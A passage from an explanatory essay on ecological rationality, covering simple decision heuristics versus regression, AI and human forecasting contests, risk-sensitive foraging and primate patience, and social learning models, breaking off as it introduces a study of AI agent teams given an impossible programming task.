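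Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999. They used 20 data sets, and the task in each was to judge which of two objects scored higher on some measure. In one, the task was to judge which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate, using cues such as the pupils' writing scores. They fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other half. They also tested take-the-best, which decides by the most valid cue that distinguishes the two objects.

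| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct in fitting | Correct in predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did best on the data it was fitted to and worst on new data. The margin was small, but experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. Ten of the data sets came from a textbook on regression, so the choice of tasks is less likely to have favoured simple rules. The results are averages over 20 environments, so they do not show which method is best in any one of them.

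Some methods can predict better than regression. In 2003 Chater, Oaksford and two colleagues tested take-the-best on the populations of German cities against a neural network, two methods that compare each city with remembered examples, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, but the complex methods did better when they had learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the cities the methods had learned from, which rewards memorisation. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat all the others at every sample size.

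A "greedy" version of take-the-best recalculates each cue's validity for the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. It fits past data better, but on the city problem it predicted no better than the complex methods. A likely reason is that each recalculation uses fewer pairs than the last, so the order of later cues depends more on chance.

### When the ignored cues could not matter

Sometimes take-the-best loses nothing by ignoring cues, because they could not have changed the answer. Suppose the right way to compare two towns is to add up the weights of the features each one has. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that take-the-best always gives the same answer as this sum if validity puts the cues in the same order as the weights, and each weight is larger than all the later ones together:

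$$w_i>\sum_{k>i}w_k$$

Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet the condition because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it. A town with only the first feature scores 8, and a town with only the other three scores 7. The first feature that differs between two towns therefore determines which town scores higher, regardless of the later features.

Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 do not meet this condition. If Town A has only the first feature and Town B has only the second and third, take-the-best picks A, but the weighted sum favours B by 5 to 4. Such conflicts are rare. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 different towns, which form 120 pairs. With these weights, the two rules give opposite answers for only 3 of the 120 pairs, and the weighted sum is tied for another 5.

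The condition guarantees that take-the-best can match the weighted sum once the agent has the right cue order, but not that the agent will learn that order from a small sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with the greedy version in two artificial environments. In one, the cues were uncorrelated and their weights met the condition, but take-the-best predicted worse than the greedy version. In the other, each cue worked like a cut-off on the quantity being predicted, such as having more than 100,000 inhabitants, and take-the-best predicted better. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, so almost all the difference came from variance.

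### A map of rules and environments

If the best rule depends on the environment, an agent needs to know which features of the environment matter. In *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) derived formulas for how often different rules pick the better of two options. They assumed three cues and an outcome that depends on a weighted sum of the cues plus noise. They examined the weighted sum itself, take-the-best, equal weighting, a rule that uses only one cue, and a rule called CONF. Someone using CONF checks cues until two favour the same option. With three cues, this always picks the option that most cues favour, so the person does not need to know which cue is most valid.

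Hogarth and Karelaia found that the spread of the weights determines which heuristic suits a task. A small calculation shows how. Take the 120 pairs of towns again, and suppose that all pairs are equally common, that there is no noise, and that someone who tallies guesses when the count is level. Leaving out pairs whose true scores are tied, the rules pick the higher-scoring town this often:

| True weights of the cues | Take-the-best | Tallying |
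|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 100% | 81% |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 97% | 87% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 100% |

Take-the-best works better when cue weights fall off steeply, and tallying when they are equal, but a person who picks the wrong rule is still right most of the time. Hogarth and Karelaia likewise found that sensible rules agree more often than one might expect, though the rules disagreed in 8 to 30% of the cases examined.

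The choice of rule matters less when outcomes are noisy or cues are correlated. If chance settled half of the comparisons in the first row, the accuracy of take-the-best would fall from 100% to 75% and tallying from 81% to 66%, which would halve the gap between them. Correlation narrows the gap because correlated cues provide much of the same information. If towns with a football team nearly always have a university too, counting both features usually gives the same answer as checking one.

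Correlation can also be negative, as when cheap flats tend to be small. Hogarth and Karelaia describe a simulation by Barbara Fasolo and colleagues in which shoppers chose among 21 options with six attributes. When some attributes mattered much more than others, shoppers who used a single attribute got at least 90% of the available value. When the attributes conflicted and shoppers gave them equal weight, each additional attribute they used improved their choices.

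How much experience the agent has also matters. Early work by Einhorn and Hogarth indicated that tallying beats regression when the cues explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten past cases per cue, and the cues are correlated. Gigerenzer and Brighton think such conditions are common in nature.

People also have to apply a rule consistently, which is harder with a weighted sum than with a heuristic. Hogarth and Karelaia estimated how well people had combined cues in about 250 tasks from earlier studies. They concluded that people who try to weigh everything generally do worse than a suitable heuristic would, unless they are unusually good at setting the weights and applying them consistently, as some people were. To benefit from a heuristic, people still have to know which one suits the task.

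### Reducing the weight of information instead of ignoring it

The case for ignoring information has a weakness that the journey example makes visible. The commuter does not have to choose between trusting the route planner completely and ignoring it. They can give a weight *w* to their own average and the rest to the planner's 30 minutes. The expected error is then

$$4(1-w)^2+\frac{36}{n}\,w^2+36$$

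After four journeys, the best weight on experience is about 0.31 and the expected error is 38.8, lower than the 40 from ignoring experience and the 45 from relying on it entirely. After 36 journeys, the best weight is 0.8 and the expected error is 36.8, again lower than both alternatives. At any sample size, giving experience the right weight is more accurate than ignoring it.

Some statistical methods work in a similar way. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks the weights of cues towards zero to keep variance down. Gigerenzer and Brighton mention it as a case where bias helps, but the regression in the 20-data-set contest did not shrink its weights this way.

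In 2018 the psychologists Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love turned this into a general objection. They proved that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to extreme cases of Bayesian regression, in which the agent holds its initial assumptions about the cues so strongly that no data can change them. Ordinary regression, at the other extreme, makes no such assumptions. In all of their simulations, a model between these extremes predicted best. They concluded that, ignoring the effort of computation, it is never optimal to discard information entirely.

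Defenders of heuristics can reply that computation takes time and effort, and that animals and people must decide with the brains they have. Parpart and colleagues' result concerns the best possible prediction, so it does not rule out heuristics as a way of getting close to it with less computation. Defenders can also reply that someone has to choose the weight. If the commuter gave their own average a weight of 0.8 after only four journeys, the expected error would be 41.9, worse than always predicting 30. But any weight below about 0.62 would have beaten the fixed prediction, and a rough compromise is often good enough.

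The objection therefore shows that ignoring information is not an advantage in itself. Heuristics predict well when their built-in assumptions are close to the truth, for instance that the cues are about equally informative. This is consistent with the ecological account, which already explains a heuristic's success by its fit with the environment. But the account doesn't justify concluding that a simple rule will beat every complex one where data are scarce, because a complex method can include the same assumptions and apply them less rigidly.

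### Stable worlds and AI forecasters

Some of the best evidence for simple rules comes from business and finance. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that experienced retail managers treat customers who have bought nothing for nine months as inactive, and that this rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a sophisticated statistical model. In a comparison across seven investment problems, 14 optimising methods used ten years of stock data to choose a portfolio for the following month. None consistently earned better returns than dividing the money equally among the available funds, which requires no data.

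Gigerenzer draws a broader conclusion, which he calls the stable-world principle, that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, such as chess, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. On this view, complex algorithms should do poorly where the possible outcomes or their probabilities are not all known. Forecasting world events is a good test, because people should have the advantage in predicting politics, wars and company decisions.

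The forecasting platform Metaculus has run contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, did the same for the ten best bots, and compared the two on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

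By summer the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 90% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems compete directly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. De Neufville was working with one of the competing AI firms at the time. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

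ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (unusually accurate human forecasters), gives similar results. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for an ordinary person. However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time.

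These results refute the stable-world principle as a comparison between people and machines. Large language models are among the most complex algorithms ever built, and on this kind of question the best systems based on them now do about as well as the best human forecasters. Some of the questions, such as those about economic statistics, came from a fairly stable part of the world. But ForecastBench also takes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and these often call for judgement about novel, one-off events. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that one system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, though not by a statistically significant margin. The principle would be impossible to test if its defenders called an environment stable only after an algorithm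 had done well in it.

The principle is more plausible as a claim about how hard such environments are for any agent. On the ForecastBench scale, giving every event a 50% chance earns a score of 50, and being certain and right every time earns 100. The best people and the best machines both score closer to 50 than to 100.

The results also do not contradict the analysis of bias and variance. An election may have few close precedents, but a language model has more than those to draw on, because it has learned from an enormous body of text and can read the latest news. It can also use strong assumptions. Metaculus, for instance, told its own bots to lean towards the status quo because change is usually slow. None of those bots reached the top ten in the spring, so the results provide no evidence that this instruction helped.

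These contests also didn't compare AI systems with simple rules. The closest test is ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Copying is simple only because many traders have already combined their information to produce the price.

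Metaculus's team forecasts also use something close to tallying. For yes-or-no questions, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, so each member counts equally. This worked well for the ten best bots in the summer round, but not when the weaker bots were included: a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

It is less clear how AI systems do on questions these contests leave out. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. This is a fair point, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems had improved since then but still trailed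 the best superforecasters.

Agents that learn from past cases have the most difficulty when the world changes rapidly, as it has with AI progress. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated this progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. Under the stable-world principle, people should have the advantage over machines when the world is changing quickly, but here the human forecasters were as wrong as the AI ones.

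## Risk: when a preference for variable rewards pays

The forecasters in these contests faced uncertainty, because nobody could list everything that might happen or say how likely it was. A bird that has visited the same two feeders a hundred times faces the easier problem of risk, where outcomes vary but the agent knows or can learn their probabilities.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage recommended expected utility as a standard for good choices, but only in what he called small worlds, where the agent knows every possible state of affairs and its consequences. This includes lotteries but not planning a picnic, where something unforeseen may happen. Gigerenzer points out that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory there. Savage also excluded chess, which nobody can calculate in full.

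Experience can turn uncertainty into risk by teaching an animal the odds. In an experiment that cogsci.nl describes, apes chose between a sure piece of food and a gamble on two other pieces, which they could see on only some trials. At first they took the sure piece more often when the other two were hidden. By the second session this difference had gone, presumably because the apes had learned that the gamble yielded the same on average either way. But an animal that gives up on an option after one bad result will never learn its odds.

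In foraging research, risk means variation in the reward, not danger. If two options give the same average reward, a risk-averse animal prefers the steadier one and a risk-prone animal prefers the more variable one.

### A forager with a deadline

Suppose a small bird in winter needs *R* units of food by nightfall to survive until morning. It can feed in either of two places, and both yield 10 units a day on average. The daily yield has a standard deviation of 1 in the steady place and 4 in the variable place. If yields follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the bird's chance of falling short is

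$$P(x<R)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *Φ(z)* is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations from its mean. A need of 8 units is two standard deviations below the mean in the steady place but only half a standard deviation below it in the variable place.

| Units needed by nightfall | Steady place fails | Variable place fails |
|---|---|---|
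| 2 | almost never | 2% |
| 8 | 2% | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 98% | 69% |
| 18 | almost always | 98% |

A bird that needs 8 units should feed in the steady place, and a bird that needs 12 should feed in the variable one, even though the two places are the same in both cases. If the goal is survival and the chance baseline is a bird that picks a place at random each morning, a bird that always chooses the steady place has a fit of 1 when it needs 8 units and −1 when it needs 12. A bird that always chooses the variable place has a fit of −1 when it needs 8 and 1 when it needs 12. Neither preference is the intelligent one in general, but a bird that switches according to its needs does as well as possible in both cases.

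Under the energy budget rule, an animal should play safe if it expects to have enough energy by dusk and gamble if it expects to fall short. The biologist David Stephens derived the rule in 1981. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, add that the strength of the preference should depend on how close the animal is to the threshold. A bird that needs only 2 units loses almost nothing by gambling, so natural selection acts only weakly against it.

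The best choice also changes if the bird has more than one goal. Suppose it needs 8 units of food to survive, which is worth 5 expected offspring, and 12 to survive and breed, which is worth 7. A place that always yields 10 units is worth 5. A place that yields 8 or 12 with equal probability is worth 6, and one that yields 4 or 16 with equal probability is worth 3.5, so the bird should prefer moderate variation to either none or a lot. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) discusses a model of this kind that could explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an intermediate amount of variation.

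### Testing the rule

Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested the idea in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, small American birds. The birds chose between a feeding station with a constant number of millet seeds and one where the number varied. They preferred the constant station after one hour without food and the variable one after four. Juncos also turned to variable food when the temperature fell, according to *Intersection of effort and risk*. Cold is a good test of the rule because it raises the bird's needs without changing the food.

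Later results were much less favourable. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden, in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable patches when the journey between patches was short. When the journey was long, which made food harder to get, they spent equal time in both kinds. This was a shift in the predicted direction, but the rats did not come to prefer variable patches.

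Lim and colleagues defend the rule by noting that the failures tended to involve larger species, which are in less danger of starving overnight. They also argue that animals far from the threshold may do anything, since their choice hardly affects their survival. Both points are reasonable, but researchers could use the second to explain away almost any result. It is testable only if they estimate the animal's needs and expected reserves before they see its choices.

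The order of an animal's choices provides another test of the rule. A bird that gambles because it expects to fall short is even further behind after a loss, so it should keep gambling. Houston and Rosenström report that monkeys and people often do the opposite, repeating a gamble after a win and abandoning it after a loss. This suggests that the rule is a poor general theory of how animals deal with risk, but it does not refute the rule for small birds in winter, because people in laboratories are not close to starvation.

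### Risk preferences in primates

Researchers can also connect risk with the environment by comparing species that feed differently. Heilbronner and colleagues (2008) offered chimpanzees and bonobos a choice between four pieces of food and a gamble that gave one piece or seven with equal probability, so both options averaged four pieces. The chimpanzees preferred the gamble and the bonobos preferred the sure reward.

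De Petrillo and Rosati (2019), in *Ecological rationality*, attribute the difference to how the two species live in the wild. Chimpanzees eat fruit that varies greatly with the season, hunt monkeys, and use tools to reach hidden food, so they often work for food they may not get. Bonobos rely more on evenly spread herbs, seldom hunt, and have not been seen using tools in the wild.

Capuchin monkeys are a test of this explanation because they feed in a similar way to chimpanzees, although the two lineages separated 40 to 45 million years ago. Capuchins crack nuts with stones and sometimes catch small animals. If feeding habits shape attitudes to risk, they should gamble as chimpanzees do. In *Do tufted capuchin monkeys play the odds?* (2015), De Petrillo and three colleagues tested ten capuchins, varying the probability of the larger reward. The capuchins consistently preferred the gamble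 when it was the same as the one the apes had faced. People offered similar choices between foods gambled about as much as chimpanzees, although people tend to avoid risk when the reward is money.

The preference for gambling is also evidence against the theory that attitudes to risk are a side effect of memory. In this theory, an animal remembers rewards with an error proportional to their size, so it remembers large ones less precisely. It then draws one remembered amount for each option and picks the larger. If the error is 40%, which fits starlings, a remembered seven from the gamble is larger than a remembered four from the sure option about 82% of the time, and a remembered one is larger about 3% of the time, so the animal would choose the gamble in about 43% of trials. The theory always predicts at least a slight preference for the sure reward in gambles of this kind, so it cannot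 explain the choices of chimpanzees or capuchins.

But chimpanzees are probably not risk-prone in general. In Heilbronner's gamble, the worst result was still one piece of food. Keupp, Grueneisen and colleagues (2021) tested 23 chimpanzees with a gamble that could yield no food, in *Reduced risk-seeking in chimpanzees in a zero-outcome game*, and found them on the whole neutral or inclined to avoid the risk. Bonobos are not consistently cautious either. *Nonhuman gamblers* describes an experiment in which apes chose between a small piece of food and a larger one hidden in one of up to four bowls. Chimpanzees gambled more than bonobos, as before, but all four species of great ape preferred the gamble overall.

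Small changes in procedure can alter the result too. Houston and Rosenström describe a study of gorillas and orangutans in which the gamble involved either several cups, one of which hid a reward, or a single cup that held a reward with the same probability. The apes preferred the gamble only when there were several cups. Rhesus macaques have repeatedly gambled in laboratories, yet they avoided risk when foraging in a large enclosure. Such results make it hard to describe a species' attitude to risk without naming the task.

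### Patience

Waiting for food is also a gamble, because a delayed reward may never come. De Petrillo and Rosati therefore expect risk-tolerant species to be patient too, whereas many psychologists associate risk-taking with impulsiveness.

Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The ecology and evolution of patience in two new world monkeys*, compared common marmosets with cotton-top tamarins. Each animal chose between a small reward now and a larger one after a delay. The five marmosets waited significantly longer than the six tamarins, almost twice as long by De Petrillo and Rosati's account, though the sample was small. Marmosets gouge holes in trees and wait for gum to flow out, while tamarins catch insects, which escape if the monkey hesitates. The two species have similar bodies, brains and social lives, so these are unlikely to explain the difference.

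When the larger reward was further away instead of later, tamarins travelled greater distances for it than marmosets did, so they are not simply worse at self-control. In the wild, they also range more widely for fruit and insects. Ranking the two species by how long they wait for more food would give the opposite order from ranking them by how far they travel for it.

Other researchers offered apes and capuchins two pieces of food immediately or six after a delay, and adjusted the delay until the animal had no preference. The table combines their results with those for the smaller monkeys.

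| Species | Average wait | Relevant feeding habits |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | about 120 seconds | seasonal fruit, hunting, tools |
| Capuchin | 80 seconds | nuts cracked with stones, some hunting |
| Bonobo | 74 seconds | evenly spread herbs, little hunting |
| Marmoset | under 15 seconds | tree gum |
| Tamarin | about 8 seconds | fruit and insects |

De Petrillo and Rosati stress that capuchins wait far longer than the other South American monkeys. But the capuchins' average is only six seconds above that of bonobos, whose feeding habits are supposed to make them less patient. Body size may explain part of the pattern. According to innovations-report's *Primates and patience*, Stevens compared 13 primate species and found that patience increased with body mass, brain size, lifespan and home range. De Petrillo and Rosati emphasise home range, because animals that range widely spend longer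 looking for food. However, large animals also tend to have large brains, long lives and large ranges, and 13 species are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

The task also affects how patient animals appear. In a 2001 study, blue jays often took a smaller, earlier reward when waiting would have brought them more food overall. When they had to decide whether to stay in a patch of food or leave it, they got close to the most food possible. A rule of taking whatever brings the most food in the short term works well for deciding when to leave a patch, but it made the birds look impulsive in the first task. The starlings that chose useless information may have failed for a similar reason.

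### Explanations fitted after the fact

With only two species to compare, a researcher can nearly always find a difference in diet that seems to explain a difference in behaviour. Such explanations are flexible, and researchers have used an unpredictable food supply to explain both why chimpanzees prefer variable rewards and why lemurs avoid them. The researchers who tested lemurs argued that Madagascar's harsh, unpredictable conditions should have made the animals avoid risk. The lemurs did avoid it, and some still chose the constant reward when the variable one was twice as large on average.

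Houston and Rosenström point out a gap in the argument. An animal can cope with a varying food supply by storing food or using less energy, and it has no reason to prefer a variable reward when it can get the same average amount for certain. The bird at nightfall should gamble because it expects to fall short. Even a bird with a very unpredictable food supply should choose the certain reward on a day when it expects to have enough. Houston and Rosenström also object to a study that found wolves more risk-prone than dogs. The animals chose between a dry food pellet and a gamble on either a preferred food or a stone. A wolf might take this gamble because it likes the better food so much, even if it has no preference for variation.

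The capuchin experiment is better evidence, because the researchers derived their prediction from the apes and then tested it on a distant species. But a single prediction about whether a species will prefer a gamble or a sure reward could easily be right by luck. Several independent predictions would be far more convincing. If researchers predicted which species in each of eight unrelated pairs would gamble more, and each guess had an even chance of being right, the chance of getting all eight right by luck would be 1 in 256.

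A better study would first measure, in the field, how much each species' food intake varies from day to day and how often the animals nearly run short of food. The researchers would use a model to make predictions from these measurements, and publish the predictions before testing any animals. They would choose pairs of closely related species with different diets from many branches of the family tree, so that shared ancestry could not explain the pattern. One comparison of self-control has already covered 23 primate species, so a study on this scale is feasible.

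All the animals would have to be equally hungry relative to their needs and choose between different amounts of the same food. The researchers would use more than one procedure, since the number of cups can change the result, and record every choice in order, as Houston and Rosenström recommend. They could also raise some animals of each species on a steady food supply and others on a variable one. If species raised on the same kind of supply no longer differed, the animals would probably have learned their attitude to risk from their own surroundings.

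## Social context: when copying others pays

The juncos that chose between two feeding stations faced odds that no other bird could change. In a flock, a bird can also watch where others find seeds and join them. How well this works depends on how many of the others are searching, because if every bird only watches, none finds anything.

Social learning is learning from what others do or achieve, and individual learning is learning from one's own trials. Social learning strategies differ in when the agent copies and whom it copies, such as the majority or the most successful member of the group.

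### Rogers's model

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, worked out the value of copying for an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Its environment has two states, each with one right behaviour. The right behaviour adds *b* to a snerdwump's baseline fitness *w*, and the wrong one subtracts *b*. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but finding it costs them a share *c* of the benefit. Copiers pay nothing and adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a probability *u* of a disturbance, after which both states are equally likely. If a share *p* of the population copies, the average fitness of individual learners (*I*) and social learners (*S*) is

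$$W_I=w+b(1-c),\qquad W_S=w+b\,\frac{(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}$$

A copier's information always goes back to some individual learner, perhaps through a long chain of other copiers. The more copiers there are, the longer the chain tends to be, and the more likely it is that the environment has changed in the meantime. Rogers drew the curves for *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8, which give these values:

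| Share who copy | Individual learner | Copier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.100 | 1.200 | 1.100 |
| 28% | 1.100 | 1.153 | 1.115 |
| 56% | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 75% | 1.100 | 1.059 | 1.069 |
| Almost all | 1.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Copiers spread as long as they do better than individual learners, so natural selection takes the population to 56% copiers. Everyone then has a fitness of 1.1, the same as if copying had never evolved. This result is known as Rogers's paradox because most people assume that learning from others benefits a species. The population would do best with about 28% copiers, but at that level any individual learner would gain by starting to copy.

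The paradox depends on the assumption that each agent learns in only one way. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, introduces a "critical" social learner that can do both. Suppose it copies first and experiments only if the copied behaviour fails. In the tutorial's version of the model, individual learners start with a fitness of 1, lose 0.2 for experimenting, and gain 1 if they find the right behaviour, which they do half the time. Their average fitness is therefore 1.3. If a share *q* of the previous generation's behaviour still works, the critical learner's average is 1.3 + 0.7*q*. It does as well as an individual learner just after the environment has changed, when *q* is 0, and better at any other time. However, it must be able to tell whether a copied behaviour works, which is easier with a fishing net than with a remedy for a slow disease.

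### Searching for solutions as a group

In Rogers's model a behaviour is either right or wrong, but many real problems have solutions of varying quality, and changing one part of a solution can make another part work less well. Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape where each point is a possible solution and its height is the payoff. An agent that only moves uphill may get stuck on a low hill, unable to reach much higher ones.

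Two studies had produced conflicting results on how closely connected the members of a group should be when searching such a landscape. In 2007, Lazer and Friedman simulated groups and found that poorly connected ones reached better solutions in the long run. In 2012, Mason and Watts ran an experiment with people and found that well-connected groups did better.

Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016), in *Collective search on rugged landscapes*, suspected that the two studies disagreed because they had used different landscapes. They simulated 100 agents for 100 steps on 15 landscapes, and repeated each simulation 100 times. Thirteen, including Mason and Watts's, were two-dimensional maps of about a million places, with between 56 and 88,457 peaks. The other two were of Lazer and Friedman's type, in which a solution is a string of 20 binary digits and each digit's contribution to the solution's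 value depends on some of the other digits.

The agents used these methods:

- Local search: on a map, examine the eight neighbouring places and move to the best if it is an improvement. On a string, change one random digit and keep the change if it helps.
- Random search: try a place anywhere in the landscape and move there if it is better.
- Imitate-the-best: look at three other agents and adopt the best of their solutions if it beats one's own.
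- A mixture: imitate the best, and search individually if that brings no improvement. In one version the individual search was always local, and in the other it was random one time in five.

Each of the first three methods made up one condition. Barkoczi and colleagues tested each of the two mixtures in two networks, one in which every agent could copy every other and one in which each agent had only four contacts. This made seven conditions in total.

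Combining copying with some random search worked best overall, by a large margin. Random search kept finding new solutions, and copying spread the good ones. Agents that only copied usually did better than agents that only searched, but they could never improve on the best solution the group started with.

Random search beat local search on all 13 maps but lost on both string landscapes. Barkoczi and colleagues suggest that agents on the string landscapes can climb to a given peak from further away. Step size probably matters too, because an agent can cross at most a tenth of a map in 100 steps of local search, whereas 20 changes are enough to turn any string into any other.

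Landscapes with more peaks were generally harder, but the number of peaks explained less than a third of the variation in payoffs. One landscape had more than 50,000 peaks but was still fairly easy, perhaps because its average payoff was the highest of the 15.

The best network also depended on the landscape. On the string landscapes and some of the maps, groups with few contacts ended up with better solutions, because good solutions spread slowly and agents kept exploring in the meantime. On Mason and Watts's map, fully connected groups led at first and the others caught up later. Each of the earlier studies could therefore have been right about its own landscape, although the simulated advantage on Mason and Watts's map was only temporary. It remains unclear why a landscape favours one network over another. Mason and Watts's map and the simpler string landscape have almost the same number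 of peaks (1,090 and 1,143), yet the two networks ranked in opposite orders on them.

### Copying the majority or the best

The two studies may also disagree because their agents copied different peers. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) tested this in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, using 100 agents that searched strings of 15 digits for 200 steps. In the simple task, each digit contributed to the payoff separately, so there was only one peak. In the complex task, the digits affected one another's contributions and there were many peaks.

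Barkoczi and Galesic simulated agents that each looked at the solutions of three or nine contacts and picked out either the best or the most common. An agent adopted this solution only if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit of its own. The researchers compared ten networks and ran each combination 1,000 times.

| | Copy the best member | Copy the majority |
|---|---|---|
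| Simple task | Finds the peak fastest | Finds the same peak later |
| Complex task, early on | Best results | Slower improvement |
| Complex task, in the long run | Group gets stuck on a lower peak | Best results, if agents look at only three contacts |
| Better network for the complex task | One that spreads solutions slowly | One that spreads solutions quickly |

Copying the majority spreads a good solution more slowly than copying the best performer. Suppose one agent in ten holds the best solution so far. An agent who looks at three random contacts and copies the best has a 27% chance of finding it. An agent who copies the majority has only about a 3% chance, because at least two of the three contacts must hold it. Copying the best can spread a fairly good solution through the whole group before anyone has found a better one. When agents copy the majority, most of them go on experimenting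 for longer, but the chance of adopting a solution rises to 50% once half the group holds it.

Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents copied the best member, which would explain why they did better with fewer connections. Mason and Watts's participants were especially likely to copy a solution shared by at least two of their three neighbours, which suggests that they followed the majority. This explanation based on copying rules is compatible with the one based on landscapes. In both, a group does badly if its network and copying rule both push it to settle too early, or both keep it exploring for too long.

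Barkoczi and Galesic acknowledge that every agent in a simulated group used the same rule. Their results therefore help in choosing a rule for a whole group, but they don't show what one member should do. A lone agent that copied the best member in a group of majority-copiers might do very well, because it would benefit from the others' exploration without ending it. Rogers's copiers likewise do best when they are rare.

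The abilities of a group's members also matter. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2024), in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*, simulated 1,000 agents whose skills differed, so that the same solution was worth more to some than to others. On simple tasks, this diversity always slowed the group down. On complex tasks, diverse groups did worse than uniform ones when agents had about four contacts each, but better when they had about 40. In other simulations, *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* found that natural selection favoured social learning most in agents of intermediate capacity, and favoured it more strongly in complex environments.

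### People foraging together

Unlike simulated agents, which follow the rule they are programmed with, people can change how much they copy. Wu, Deffner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, using a version of the video game Minecraft with 128 people. Participants had two minutes to search a field of 400 blocks, a quarter of which contained rewards. When someone found a reward, a blue splash appeared that other players could see if they were looking that way.

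In some rounds the rewards were clustered, so a splash was a sign of more rewards nearby, while in others they were scattered at random and a splash gave no clue to the neighbouring blocks. The researchers told participants which kind of field was coming. Everyone played some rounds alone and others in a group of four. To see how often one person would seem to follow another by coincidence, the researchers overlaid the paths of people who had searched identical fields alone.

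People followed one another more often than in this comparison when rewards were clustered, and less often when they were scattered. In a statistical model of each player's next choice, the influence of a successful player was 1.0 in clustered fields and 0.29 in scattered ones. In clustered fields, people also copied more the longer they had gone without a reward, and those who adjusted their copying more tended to collect more rewards.

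People adjusted only partly, since successful players still attracted others where following them was useless. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to drop a habit that usually helps, or may have seen patterns in the random fields. Following someone is also an easy way to decide where to go next.

Playing in a group did not reliably increase rewards, even in clustered fields, after the researchers accounted for shared fields being depleted faster. Players gained information from one another but also competed for the same blocks.

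In a related experiment, copying helped individuals and hurt their groups. Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024), in *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*, had 40 groups of four search a virtual courtyard for buried coins. The 240 coins lay either in 5 rich patches or in 15 poorer ones. A player who saw someone digging could join them and share what was left.

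When there were 5 rich patches, players who more often joined patches that others had found collected more coins. But groups collected fewer coins when more players tended to dig at the same patch. A player who joins a patch takes coins that the finder would have dug up anyway, and isn't looking for a new patch while digging there.

Half the groups earned money for each player's own coins and half for the group's total. Individually paid players each collected about eight fewer coins when the patches were few and rich than when they were many and poor, while group-paid players did equally well in both. Group-paid players were also less inclined to head for a successful teammate, though the difference in how often they joined a patch was small and uncertain. The same amount of copying in the same courtyard could therefore be good or bad, depending on whether the goal was a player's own total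 or the group's.

### AI agents in company

AI agents increasingly work in teams, and a team can behave quite differently from one of its members working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

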